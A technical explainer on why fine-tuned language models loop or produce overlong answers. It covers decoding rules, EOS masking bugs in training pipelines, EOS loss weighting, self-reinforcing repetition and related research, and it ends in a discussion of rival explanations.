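# Direct Preference Optimization against repetitive and overlong outputs in fine-tuned language models

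## How a language model produces an answer and ends it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on example answers so that it works as an assistant, a transcriber or a writer of code. A persistent fault of fine-tuned models is that some of their answers do not end where they should. The model may repeat the answer, get stuck on one line, or keep going until the software running it cuts it off. One remedy is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Understanding how a model produces text, and especially how it stops, makes it easier to follow what DPO changes.

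A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the output so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide to a widely used open-source library for running language models, this continues up to a set length or until the model produces an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. EOS is part of the vocabulary, so the model assigns it a probability at every position, and the response ends the first time the decoding rule picks it.

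Chat models may use an end-of-turn token to finish a reply. Meta's *Llama 4* documentation lists an end-of-text token, which only the pretrained models produce, and an end-of-turn token, which the chat versions produce at the end of a reply. (EOS stands for both from here on.) A sample in the same documentation shows how a model behaves when it has not been trained to treat a prompt as a question. The pretrained model receives a short list of fruits with their French names, ending in "cherry is". It supplies "cerise", continues with date, elderberry and nine more fruits, and breaks off at "pear". This is a good way to continue the list, but it is far too long as an answer to what a cherry is called in French.

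The decoding rule also affects whether a response stops. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that after a complete answer the model gives EOS a probability of 0.3 and a line break 0.7. Greedy decoding always takes the line break, whereas sampling ends the response 30% of the time. The temperature setting, τ, changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to one, which favours the most probable token when τ is below 1. At τ = 0.5, the chance of EOS in the example drops to about 16%, and as τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

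Many default settings add top-p truncation, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability of p and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that this can make it impossible for the model to leave a repetition. With p at 0.95, a repeating token with a probability of 0.95 or more becomes the only candidate, so sampling, like greedy decoding, cannot pick EOS.

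Greedy decoding is the default in Hugging Face's library, and it suits tasks such as transcription and translation, where the input largely fixes the output. But it can also produce repetitive text. In an example from Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, a small pretrained model completes the prompt "I look forward to" with "seeing you all again!" and then produces line breaks until it reaches the length limit.

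That limit exists because nothing guarantees that the decoding rule will ever pick EOS. The person running the model sets a maximum number of tokens, and the software stops there even if the text is unfinished. The library's default is 20 tokens; Chen and Wang allowed 3,000 in their experiments. A response can therefore end either with EOS or at the limit, and the difference matters when measuring length. *How Much is Left?* (2026), a study of whether a model's internal states carry information about how much output remains, counts a response as naturally terminated only if the model produced EOS, and counts EOS as its last token. A response cut off at the limit would have been longer, but by an unknown amount.

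### Supervised fine-tuning

Models learn to produce EOS mostly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that gives high probability to the tokens of example responses. Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, y_T for the tokens of the example response, with EOS as the last token y_T. The SFT loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

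p_θ is the probability under the model with its current parameters θ, and y_{<t} stands for the response tokens before position t. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. It is zero if that probability was 1 and grows without bound as the probability approaches 0. Prompt tokens normally contribute nothing to the loss. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation, the software by default computes the loss over the response alone when a dataset stores prompts and responses separately.

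Suppose a response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and EOS. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, which add up to a loss of 1.02. Most of this loss comes from the EOS term. Raising the probability of EOS to 0.9, with the others unchanged, would reduce the loss to 0.43. SFT therefore teaches a model to stop, provided that the loss includes the EOS term, which faults in how a training pipeline handles EOS can remove.

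The position of EOS in the training examples determines what the model learns about stopping. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this deliberately, with training responses that contain a first answer followed by a critique of it. If the critique confirms the answer, EOS comes directly after it, but if the critique finds an error, a revised answer comes next instead. The loss then pushes the model towards stopping in the first case and continuing in the second.

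The probability of each token depends on the preceding tokens, y_{<t}, which during training always come from the example answer. Even if the model would have written "Lyon" instead of "Paris", it is still given "Paris" when it is trained to predict the full stop. In use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Good example answers do not state their conclusion four times, so SFT on them never trains the model to predict EOS after that kind of repetition.

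### Three faults and how to measure them

Complaints about "repetition" and "rambling" cover three faults.

A model can keep repeating an answer it has already finished. For example, when someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra. The capital of Australia is Canberra. The capital of Australia is Canberra." and continues to the token limit. The first sentence completed the task, so the model should have produced the end-of-sequence (EOS) token after it.

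*Looping inside an answer.* Someone asks for the planets in order from the Sun. The model writes "Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars, Earth, Mars, Earth, Mars" and never reaches Jupiter. An earlier EOS token would not have fixed it, because the list was still incomplete when the repetition began.

A model can give a correct answer that is too long. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model replies: "The capital of Australia is Canberra. Many people expect Sydney, which is larger. Canberra lies inland, between Sydney and Melbourne. Would you like to hear about other capitals?" Then it produces EOS. The response ends by itself and repeats nothing, but only the first sentence answers the question.

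Here, a loop is output that repeats the same token or passage until a length limit stops it. An overlong response continues after the task is complete, whether or not it loops. The endless Canberra example is both, the planets example is only a loop, and the chatty reply is only overlong.

Real cases resemble the invented ones. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) used a model to analyze the code of a banking system. When asked to list each method call once, the model repeated one line dozens of times. When asked for a diagram in a text-based drawing language, it repeated a closing statement until it reached the output limit. When it wrote numbered business rules, it copied rules 11 to 16 under new numbers from rule 17 on.

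The simplest measure is the share of outputs that hit the token limit. It needs no analysis of the text, but it also counts long answers that merely ran out of room. Researchers therefore look for repeated n-grams, an n-gram being a run of n consecutive tokens. Their criteria differ:

- Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, a paper on models that transcribe scanned documents, require both signs at once: the output hit the limit and it contains repeated n-grams.
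- Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, flag a response if some 30-gram appears in it at least 20 times, anywhere.
- Chen and Wang flag a span of at least four tokens that occurs at least five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens.

These choices affect the count. Chen and Wang's criterion also catches repetition that eventually stops. It flagged 21% of responses from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. The prompts asked for structured output such as tables, logs or JSON (a common data format), and each model ran with its developers' recommended sampling settings. The repetition continued to the limit in 59 and 54 of 360 responses, or 16% and 15%. A rule that requires verbatim copies in direct succession would probably miss the renumbered business rules, since the number changes each time. A count of long n-grams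 anywhere in the text is more likely to catch them. No n-gram rule can distinguish a repeated finished answer from a loop in the middle of one, because that requires a person or a program to judge whether the answer was already complete.

A loop count misses answers that are overlong but not repetitive, so length needs its own measure, usually the mean number of tokens. Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to models that reason at length before answering. They compared a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, with QwQ-32B, the larger model that generated its training examples. Under greedy decoding, the small model looped in 30% of its responses and the larger one in 4%. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the small model's responses were still substantially longer than the larger model's.

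A few looping outputs can distort the mean length. If 98 answers have 200 tokens each and two loops run to a limit of 8,192, the mean is 360, although the typical answer still has 200. Halving the limit would cut the mean to about 278 with the same model. It is safer to report the share of outputs that reach the limit separately and to average only over responses that ended with EOS.

An answer that runs on can also be marked wrong. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, traced a model's collapse on a reasoning benchmark to a fault in how training had treated EOS. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing.

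### What a looping request costs

A reader can ignore the repetition in a single answer, but a loop is a bigger problem for whoever runs the model, because a server handles many requests at once on the same hardware. Each active request takes up memory roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it has processed, and the available memory limits how many requests can run at the same time. A looping request keeps growing until it reaches the length limit, so it takes up more memory than other requests, and for longer.

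Cardoso and colleagues measured this by serving Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, on one GPU with greedy decoding and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They sent it three sets of document pages, with at most 30 requests at a time, and logged when each request started and finished. They counted a request as looping if it hit the token limit and a person found repetition at the end of the output.

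To estimate the time lost, they recalculated each run as if every looping request had taken the average time of a healthy one:

| Set of pages | Observed time | Estimated time without loops | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 min | 19.5 min | 10% |
| 2 | 11.2 min | 10.8 min | 4% |
| 3 | 7.3 min | 4.2 min | 42% |

The 42% figure fits batch jobs better than a busy public service. In the third set, every healthy request had finished almost three minutes before the end, and the processor spent the rest of the run on loops alone. A service with a steady stream of new requests would have filled those idle places. However, the estimates are too low in one respect, because they leave out the processing needed to detect loops and run the failed pages again.

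The effect on neighbouring requests applies to both kinds of service. Cardoso and colleagues compared how long healthy requests took with and without a loop in progress. They counted a loop as in progress only once it had lasted longer than 99% of healthy requests. The mean time rose from 54.6 to 73.2 seconds in the first set, from 30.8 to 52.8 in the second and from 9.9 to 11.4 in the third, increases of 15% to 71%. This compares different stretches of the same run, and the pages in them may also have differed, so some of the gap could have other causes. Still, the mean rose in all three sets, as one would expect from shared memory.

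Wang and colleagues saw larger delays in their banking application, where the model fell into repetition in 75% to 80% of runs. Repetition increased the processing time from the normal 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes.

### Preference pairs and DPO

SFT trains a model on responses to imitate, while DPO also uses responses to avoid. Its training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. To reduce repetition, the chosen response might state that the capital is Canberra and end, while the rejected one states it over and over. To reduce excess length, the rejected response might be the chatty version that is correct but too long. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The training data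 therefore includes text that has already become repetitive or too long, which good example answers leave out, and labels it as the worse of two responses.

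## Why supervised fine-tuning can leave the stopping point unlearned

When a fault in the training pipeline removes the EOS token from the SFT loss, the loss still falls and the answers may still improve, but the model gets no training in where to stop. The share of the training that is lost depends on the length of the answers.

### One term in two, or one in 301

Suppose the correct response to a multiple-choice question is "B" followed by EOS. Before training, the model gives "B" a probability of 0.25 and gives EOS a probability of 0.05 after "B". The loss has two terms, 1.39 for the letter and 3.00 for EOS, so one of the example's two training targets is ending the response.

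Suppose the software masks EOS, leaving its term out of the loss. Training can then raise the probability of "B" to 0.99 and bring the loss close to zero without teaching the model to stop after "B". If the probability of EOS there stays at 0.05, the model picks the right letter 99% of the time, but only about 5% of its outputs consist of "B" and nothing else. The loss curve doesn't show this failure because it excludes the EOS term.

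EOS may not even keep its 0.05. A language model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Write z_EOS for the logit of EOS at position t and y_t for the correct token there. The slope of that position's loss term is

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log p(y_t))}{\partial z_{\text{EOS}}} = p(\text{EOS}) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = \text{EOS}]$$

At each position, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the EOS logit is the model's probability of EOS, minus 1 if EOS is the correct token. The slope is positive wherever the correct token is an ordinary word, so training lowers the logit there. Training raises the logit only at the end of the answer, where the slope is negative. If that final EOS is masked from the loss, only the updates that lower the logit remain. Each of these is small where EOS is already improbable, but the same parameters produce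 the logits at every position, so the updates can also lower the EOS logit at the end of the answer.

In a 300-token answer, EOS is one of 301 terms in the loss. That share understates its influence, because predictable words contribute little to the loss. If each of the 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9 and EOS has 0.05, the EOS term makes up about 9% of the total. Ordinary SFT can therefore teach stopping from long answers, although each answer supplies only one example of it. Mistakenly masking EOS is also harder to notice when answers are long. In this example, it lowers the average loss per token from 0.115 to 0.105, a change unlikely to look suspicious during training.

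### How a pipeline loses the EOS term

Padding is a common reason that a model doesn't learn where to stop. Training software processes several examples at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. It labels the padded positions −100 to exclude them from the loss. Some tokenizers have no padding token, and developers often reuse EOS. If the code then finds padding by looking for that token, it also excludes the EOS that ends the answer. For example, the multiple-choice answer padded to four tokens becomes "B", EOS, EOS, EOS, and all three EOS tokens get the label −100, although only the last two are padding.

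In a Hugging Face forum thread, *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user describes training a small GPT-2 model on texts with EOS added at the end. The loss decreased steadily, yet every output ran to the length limit. A later reply explains that the code that assembled the batches always masked the padding token, which was EOS. Others in the thread had the same problem.

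Some of them may have followed instructions. In *Data Collator class to use for BLOOM*, monta quotes a Hugging Face guide that recommended this combination of batching code and padding token. An older version of the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library warns that the padding and EOS tokens must differ or the model may not learn to predict EOS. According to Hugging Face, the library's current SFT software still uses EOS for padding if a tokenizer has no padding token. Sharing the token is harmless if the code masks only the positions it added, so a shared token is a reason to check the labels but does not prove that anything is wrong.

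The EOS token can also be missing from the training example. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, a bug report for the same library, vwxyzjn traced models that never stopped to how the data was prepared. vwxyzjn printed each token next to its attention mask value, which is 1 for real input and 0 for padding. Every EOS had a 0, so all of them were padding and the answer itself ended without one. vwxyzjn proposed adding EOS to the end of the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into a single string for training. With the new template, the first EOS had a 1, which marked it as real input.

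Even when EOS has a 1 in the attention mask, code that later masks by token identity would remove it from the loss. A template can also put the stop token where the loss does not cover it. When developers train only on the assistant's messages, markers in the template show where the loss should begin and end. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* describes a fix for this problem in the template for Cohere2, a family of chat models. The original template added the end-of-turn token after the code that handles the different speakers. The patched version moves the token into each speaker's part, so the markers around the assistant's message enclose it.

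The template is usually the right place to add a missing EOS token. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says templates should already include all the special tokens they need, so adding EOS again during tokenization risks a duplicate.

Truncation removes EOS from long examples only. By default, Hugging Face's SFT software limits each example to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, and keeps the start. If a prompt has 800 tokens and the response has 300 plus EOS, the software discards the last 77 tokens and trains the model on only the first 224 tokens of the response. A dataset of mixed lengths can therefore teach a model to end short answers while giving it no example of how a long one ends. Packing, which fits several examples into one block to save computation, can cause the same problem. The library's default packing method also cuts off whatever exceeds the limit, and another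 option splits examples wherever a block fills up.

The training can also be sound while the software that runs the model checks for the wrong stop token. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model on chats may teach it to produce the end-of-turn token, then run it with software that still stops only at the end-of-text token. The model finishes its answer correctly, but generation continues, and the model may write the user's next question because a new message follows an end-of-turn token in the training format.

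For one such model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells developers to set EOS to the end-of-turn token so that responses end correctly. Changing the tokenizer alone may not be enough, because Hugging Face's generation function takes its stop tokens from a separate generation configuration, as Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria* explains. Someone who adds a chat template to a pretrained model should list both the original EOS token and the end-of-turn token there.

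### Restoring the EOS loss and nothing else

Bug reports show that these faults occur, but the people who filed them usually changed several things before the model worked, whereas Li and colleagues changed only one. They had continued pretraining a model on 200 billion tokens of documents, and its scores improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks. Its score on BBH, the reasoning benchmark on which the model had collapsed, fell from 47.27 to 25.14.

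But on 5,545 of its questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the share of extracted answers that began with the correct one had risen from 50% to 69%. Of these, 63% continued past the answer, compared with 0.2% before, and the scorer rejected them because it required an exact match. About 60% of the additions began with the marker that opened a web document in the training data. In one case the model correctly answered "Yes." and then immediately generated a forum page about calculating expected returns.

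The training data had EOS in the right places, between documents, where it made up 0.1% of all tokens. But the training code masked it. Li and colleagues repeated the run with the same data and settings and restored the loss on EOS alone:

| | Before continued pretraining | EOS masked | EOS loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.27 | 25.14 | 66.44 |
| Extracted answer begins with the correct one | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
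| Of these, share with extra text | 0.18% | 62.66% | 0.31% |

In the second row, the model found the correct answer equally often with and without the EOS loss, so the 41-point difference in score comes almost entirely from whether the model stopped. Other benchmarks changed little, except for gains on some tasks that require generated text, such as a rise from 32 to 42 on a coding test. None fell by as much as one point.

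The starting model could end an answer, and training with EOS masked removed that ability, as expected if only the downward pushes on the EOS logit remain. The experiment used continued pretraining on documents. An SFT run is far shorter, so the damage there could well be smaller, but the masking works in the same way.

### When two stop tokens compete

A mismatch between stop tokens can also do harm during training itself. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied on-policy distillation, a method in which a small student model writes responses and a larger teacher model scores every token of them. The training signal for a token y_t is

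$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

In the main experiment, the student was a pretrained Qwen3 model that ended its answers with the end-of-text token, while its chat-trained teacher gave more probability to the end-of-turn token. If, at the end of an answer, the student gives end-of-text a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.01 and end-of-turn 0.89, both models are likely to stop. But the signal for the student's end-of-text token is log(0.01/0.8), or −4.4, and a negative signal makes the student less likely to produce that token again. The student hardly ever samples the end-of-turn token instead, because it gives that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹.

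In the experiment, the probability the student assigned to its own stop token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero. Responses grew until many reached the 7,168-token limit, often with the correct answer near the beginning and repetition after it.

Yang and colleagues tried letting the software stop at either token, but responses grew almost exactly as before because a token with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ almost never appears. They also tried adding up the probabilities of all stop tokens in each model and comparing the sums. In the example above, this makes the signal slightly positive, at log(0.90/0.80) = 0.12. The change shortened responses substantially in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, although the Llama student still wrote much longer answers than its teacher.

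A longer list of stop tokens helps when a chat model reliably produces an end-of-turn token that the software doesn't yet recognize. If the model gives the listed tokens almost no probability, it needs more training. The configuration files don't always show which case applies. For example, the two Gemma 3 models list the same pair of stop tokens, but the student gives more probability to one and the teacher to the other.

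Unlike on-policy distillation, SFT takes the correct token from an example and directly raises its probability, however low it was. Checkpoints of another model, K2-Horizon, show that ordinary training can change a model's preferred stop token. After pretraining, it mainly used end-of-text. Most of the shift to end-of-turn happened in the training stage before SFT, and by the end of SFT its preference was close to that of the finished model. But when Yang and colleagues distilled the finished K2-Horizon into its pretrained version, almost all responses began running to the length limit late in the run, even with the corrected signal. They could not explain this, so a token mismatch may not account for every overlong output.

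### Giving EOS more weight

If EOS is only one term among hundreds, a developer could count it more heavily. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, did this for a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They left the model itself frozen and trained small added modules on 1,000 reports, partly to imitate the model's own behaviour when its prompt contained example reports. In the part of the loss that compares the output with the reference report, each token has a weight w_t:

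$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(-\log p(y_t))}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Giving EOS a weight of 5 and every other token a weight of 1 raises EOS's share of the total loss weight in a 300-token answer from 0.3% to 1.6%.

Wu and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave the end-of-sequence (EOS) token at positions around the true end of the reference report. When the loss excluded EOS, the model gave it little probability anywhere near the end. Including EOS with a weight of 1 produced a peak at the correct position, and a weight of 5 made the peak higher.

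The peak at weight 1 did not do much for the length of the reports on MIMIC-CXR, one of the two datasets. There, 82% of reports were more than five words too long without EOS in the loss and 83% with it. (Words for disease findings also had extra weight, so EOS at weight 1 had a smaller share of this loss than in plain SFT.) A weight of 5 changed the picture:

| Length compared with the reference report | CheXpert Plus, weight 1 | CheXpert Plus, weight 5 | MIMIC-CXR, weight 1 | MIMIC-CXR, weight 5 |
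|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than five words too short | 49% | 30% | 9% | 45% |
| Within five words | 27% | 30% | 8% | 23% |
| More than five words too long | 23% | 40% | 83% | 32% |
| Mean difference in words | −11.0 | +0.3 | +23.7 | −5.0 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the heavier weight removed most of the excess length but also made many reports end too soon. This is a serious problem in a medical report, because the missing sentence may contain a finding.

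A short calculation shows why weighting can have this effect. Suppose that a fraction q of the training reports end at a certain kind of place, for instance after a sentence saying that the lungs are clear. Ordinary training leads the model towards an EOS probability of q there. With a weight of w on EOS, the loss is lowest at

$$p(\text{EOS}) = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

For q = 0.2 and w = 5, this gives a stopping probability of 0.56, so greedy decoding would now always stop at that place, even though four out of five reports continue. Where every report ends, q is 1 and the weight makes no difference. Weighting therefore distorts the model's behaviour most where the right place to stop is uncertain.

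The formula does not explain the results on CheXpert Plus, where reports were too short on average and the heavier EOS weight made them longer. The mean difference there was close to zero at weight 5, but the typical error did not shrink from its 18.7 words at weight 1. It was 19.0 words, because reports that were too long had replaced reports that were too short. On MIMIC-CXR, the typical error fell from 27.7 to 17.2 words. A developer who raises the EOS weight should therefore count early endings as well as late ones, and should first check that the loss includes the EOS term.

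### Finding the fault

A developer should first take a batch just before it enters the model, after templating, truncation and padding, and print the final tokens of each example beside their labels. The answer should end in a stop token whose label is that same token, not −100. The batch should include some of the longest examples, because truncation affects only those, and some conversations with several replies, because each reply needs its own stop token.

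Reading the configuration file does not replace this check, because training software can ignore its settings. The fine-tuning toolkit Axolotl silently ignored several settings when training models that read images, including the one that controls whether EOS counts in the loss, until a code change fixed the fault (thad0ctor, 2026, *feat*).

A program can run the check over a whole dataset. Code in the forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* confirms that the first EOS in each example has the correct label, then masks all later ones as padding. This works for single questions and answers, but in a conversation where the same token ends every message, it would mask every stop except the first.

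If the labels are correct, the next step is to measure the probability of EOS at the true end of an answer. The developer gives the model a prompt and a complete reference answer from outside the training set, leaves off the final EOS, and reads the probabilities for the next token. The developer should record the probability of each stop token as well as their sum, as Yang and colleagues did, because a high sum can come mostly from a token that the serving software does not check. The same measurement at earlier sentence endings shows whether the model distinguishes a finished answer from an unfinished one. No single threshold separates good probabilities from bad ones, but greedy decoding will stop at the true end only if a stop token is the most probable token there.

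| Labels | Stop probability after the reference answer | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOS missing or masked | Usually low | Padding, template or truncation | Correct the pipeline and repeat SFT |
| EOS present | High, but on a token the software does not check | Serving configuration | Add the token to the stop list |
| EOS present | Low | Too little training on endings | More examples with clean endings, or a moderate EOS weight |
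| EOS present | High, yet real outputs run on | The model's own outputs differ from the reference answers | Training on those outputs, for example with DPO |

Missing EOS supervision is best fixed directly. Li and colleagues recovered 41 points by changing which tokens counted in the loss, without collecting any preference pairs. DPO would be a less direct way to get the same result, and a faulty template could undermine it too. If the chosen response "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has no EOS, its probability is the probability that an output begins with that sentence. This includes outputs that go on to repeat the sentence, so raising the probability would not favour stopping.

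DPO is useful for the failures in the last row of the table. A model can give EOS a high probability after a perfect reference answer and still fail to stop when generating its own text, where one repetition makes the next more likely. Other models do stop, but only after several unnecessary paragraphs. Correct EOS labels will not shorten those answers if the training examples were just as long.

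## Why a model that misses its stop repeats the answer

Suppose a model has just written "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the decoding rule does not pick EOS. Every response in the SFT data that reached this point ended there, so SFT gave the model no example of what comes next. Its next-token probabilities now depend mostly on what it learned in pretraining, including copying from earlier in the text. Copying usually helps because names and technical terms recur throughout a document, but after a missed stop, the text available to copy is the finished answer, so the model may repeat it.

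### How copying favours another round

Attention heads in a language model bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of them, called induction heads, copy tokens from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains them with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer records at C's position that the previous token was B. At the second B, the induction head uses that record to find C and raises the probability that C comes next. These two kinds of head are enough for copying in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

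If the model starts its next sentence with "The", the same process raises the probability of "capital", then "of", and so on to the full stop. At this second full stop, the response already contains a full stop followed by "The". It cannot contain one followed by EOS, because EOS would have ended it, though earlier replies in the same chat do contain stop tokens. Copying therefore favours another sentence over stopping, and each further copy adds another example of continuing.

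### Each copy makes the next more probable

Well before today's chat models, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition. This happened with the vast majority of phrases tested, whatever their length, and even with randomly sampled ones.

In the same year, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) measured repetition in model output. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

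Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, then studied whole sentences. They repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the text to a model trained on Wikipedia articles, and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

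A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. It rose faster for ordinary sentences than for random strings, because repetition has a stronger effect on sentences that are more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce high-probability sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own answer.

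People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, and such repeats made up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia data. The model was therefore trained on very few sentence loops, yet it continued them with growing confidence.

Xu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a sentence and did not report the probability of EOS. The average could rise a great deal because of words in the middle of the sentence, where copying is easy, even if the probabilities at the end changed less. But if the first word of the next copy becomes more probable, the combined probability of EOS and every other alternative must fall.

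The problem persists in newer models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on models shrunk by removing parts, repeated the test with the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" and found that the token probabilities quickly levelled off near certainty. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models.

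### The stop-or-repeat model

A simple model shows how much self-reinforcement matters. After each copy of the answer, the language model stops with probability s and otherwise writes the answer again. This leaves out other possibilities, such as moving on to a new topic. If s stays the same, the probability of exactly n copies is

$$P(N = n) = (1-s)^{n-1}s$$

and the mean number of copies is 1/s. With s = 0.2, the mean is five copies. One output in five is correct, with a single copy, and about one in nine has more than ten. Every output stops eventually if there is no length limit.

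Now let s halve after each copy, so that it is 0.2 after the first, 0.1 after the second and 0.05 after the third. Writing s_k for the stopping probability after copy k, the chance that the output continues beyond n copies is

$$P(N > n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-s_k)$$

| Copies written | Still going if s stays at 0.2 | Still going if s halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
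| 5 | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 11% | 65% |
| 20 | 1% | 65% |

If the probability of stopping halves with each copy, about 65% of outputs never stop on their own, and nearly all the others stop within four copies. The outputs split into short ones and endless ones, even though they all have the same chance of stopping at the first boundary.

Halving is an assumption, and the levelling-off that Xu and colleagues observed suggests that s may stop falling. If s never drops below 0.01, every output eventually ends, but outputs still average about 70 copies, which turns a ten-word answer into about 700 words.

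The decoding rule can increase repetition. At s = 0.2, repeating is the more probable choice, so greedy decoding repeats forever, even without self-reinforcement. Wang and colleagues modeled their banking application mathematically and similarly found that once greedy decoding enters a self-reinforcing loop, the expected time to escape is infinite. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces an s of 0.2 to about 0.06, which raises the mean number of copies from 5 to 17 if s stays constant from copy to copy.

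With top-p truncation at 0.95, the model in the halving example cannot stop once it has written a third copy, because the probability of repeating has then reached 0.95. The 72% of outputs that continue past the second copy therefore all run to the length limit.

The first boundary is the best place to intervene, because raising s there from 0.2 to 0.9 means only 10% of outputs start repeating, whatever happens later.

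### What happens inside the network

In the stop-or-repeat model, one process produces every copy, but the first repetition and the tenth may have different causes. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave small pretrained models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences. With greedy decoding, the outputs became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then built a second set of prompts that already contained the repeated passage twice, so that the model produced the same loop by copying from its prompt.

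Two attention heads favoured continuing the loop, both after ordinary prompts and when the prompt supplied the copies. After ordinary prompts, their contribution jumped only once the text contained about two copies. Many other heads also contributed a little each after ordinary prompts, but not when the prompt supplied the copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can begin in some other way and then activate copying. This fits the idea that the model first misses its stop and then starts copying. However, they measured which tokens each head favoured and did not test whether removing the heads would end the loop.

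In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into many features, which tend to correspond to recognizable content. They activated features one by one and labelled those that made the output highly repetitive as repetition features. They measured repetition with a score from 0 to 1, based on how often words recur.

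In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, activating all these features raised the score from 0.25 to 0.66 on prompts that asked for lists, compared with 0.27 for the same number of randomly chosen features. This increase is partly a result of how Yao and colleagues selected the features, so switching them off is a more informative test. Doing so reduced the score to 0.18. On simple factual questions, where there was little repetition to remove, the score fell only from 0.15 to 0.14. Results in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B were broadly similar.

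The relationship between such features and induction heads is less clear. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) looked for individual neurons that activate during repetition and compared their locations with those of induction heads. The two were concentrated in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B, but their locations did not match well in Pythia and LLaMA models.

In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yin and colleagues made the stronger claim that induction heads cause loops by outweighing the other heads. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, though a later survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), still uses it to explain repetition. Copying probably helps sustain loops, but there is no good evidence that one circuit causes all of them.

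### Rival explanations

A model's internal components explain how it repeats itself, but not why training led it to. Researchers have blamed the decoding rule, the training objective, the mismatch between training and use, and repetition in the training data.

**Decoding.** Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large and counted those that ended in at least three copies of a phrase. With greedy decoding, 73.66% did, compared with 0.22% when sampling from the full distribution and 0.28% in human text. The model was the same each time, so the decoding rule caused the difference. Holtzman and colleagues argue that human writing is rarely the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, so always choosing the most probable token produces text unlike human writing.

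This does not explain why a loop becomes so probable once it has started. Sampling does not always prevent loops either, since the small models Chen and Wang tested looped with their developers' recommended sampling settings.

Welleck and colleagues trace the repetition to the training loss. The loss rewards giving the correct token a high probability but depends little on which token ranks first, and greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token. They also tested the model on human-written text, where its own earlier output could not cause the repetition. Its top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word.

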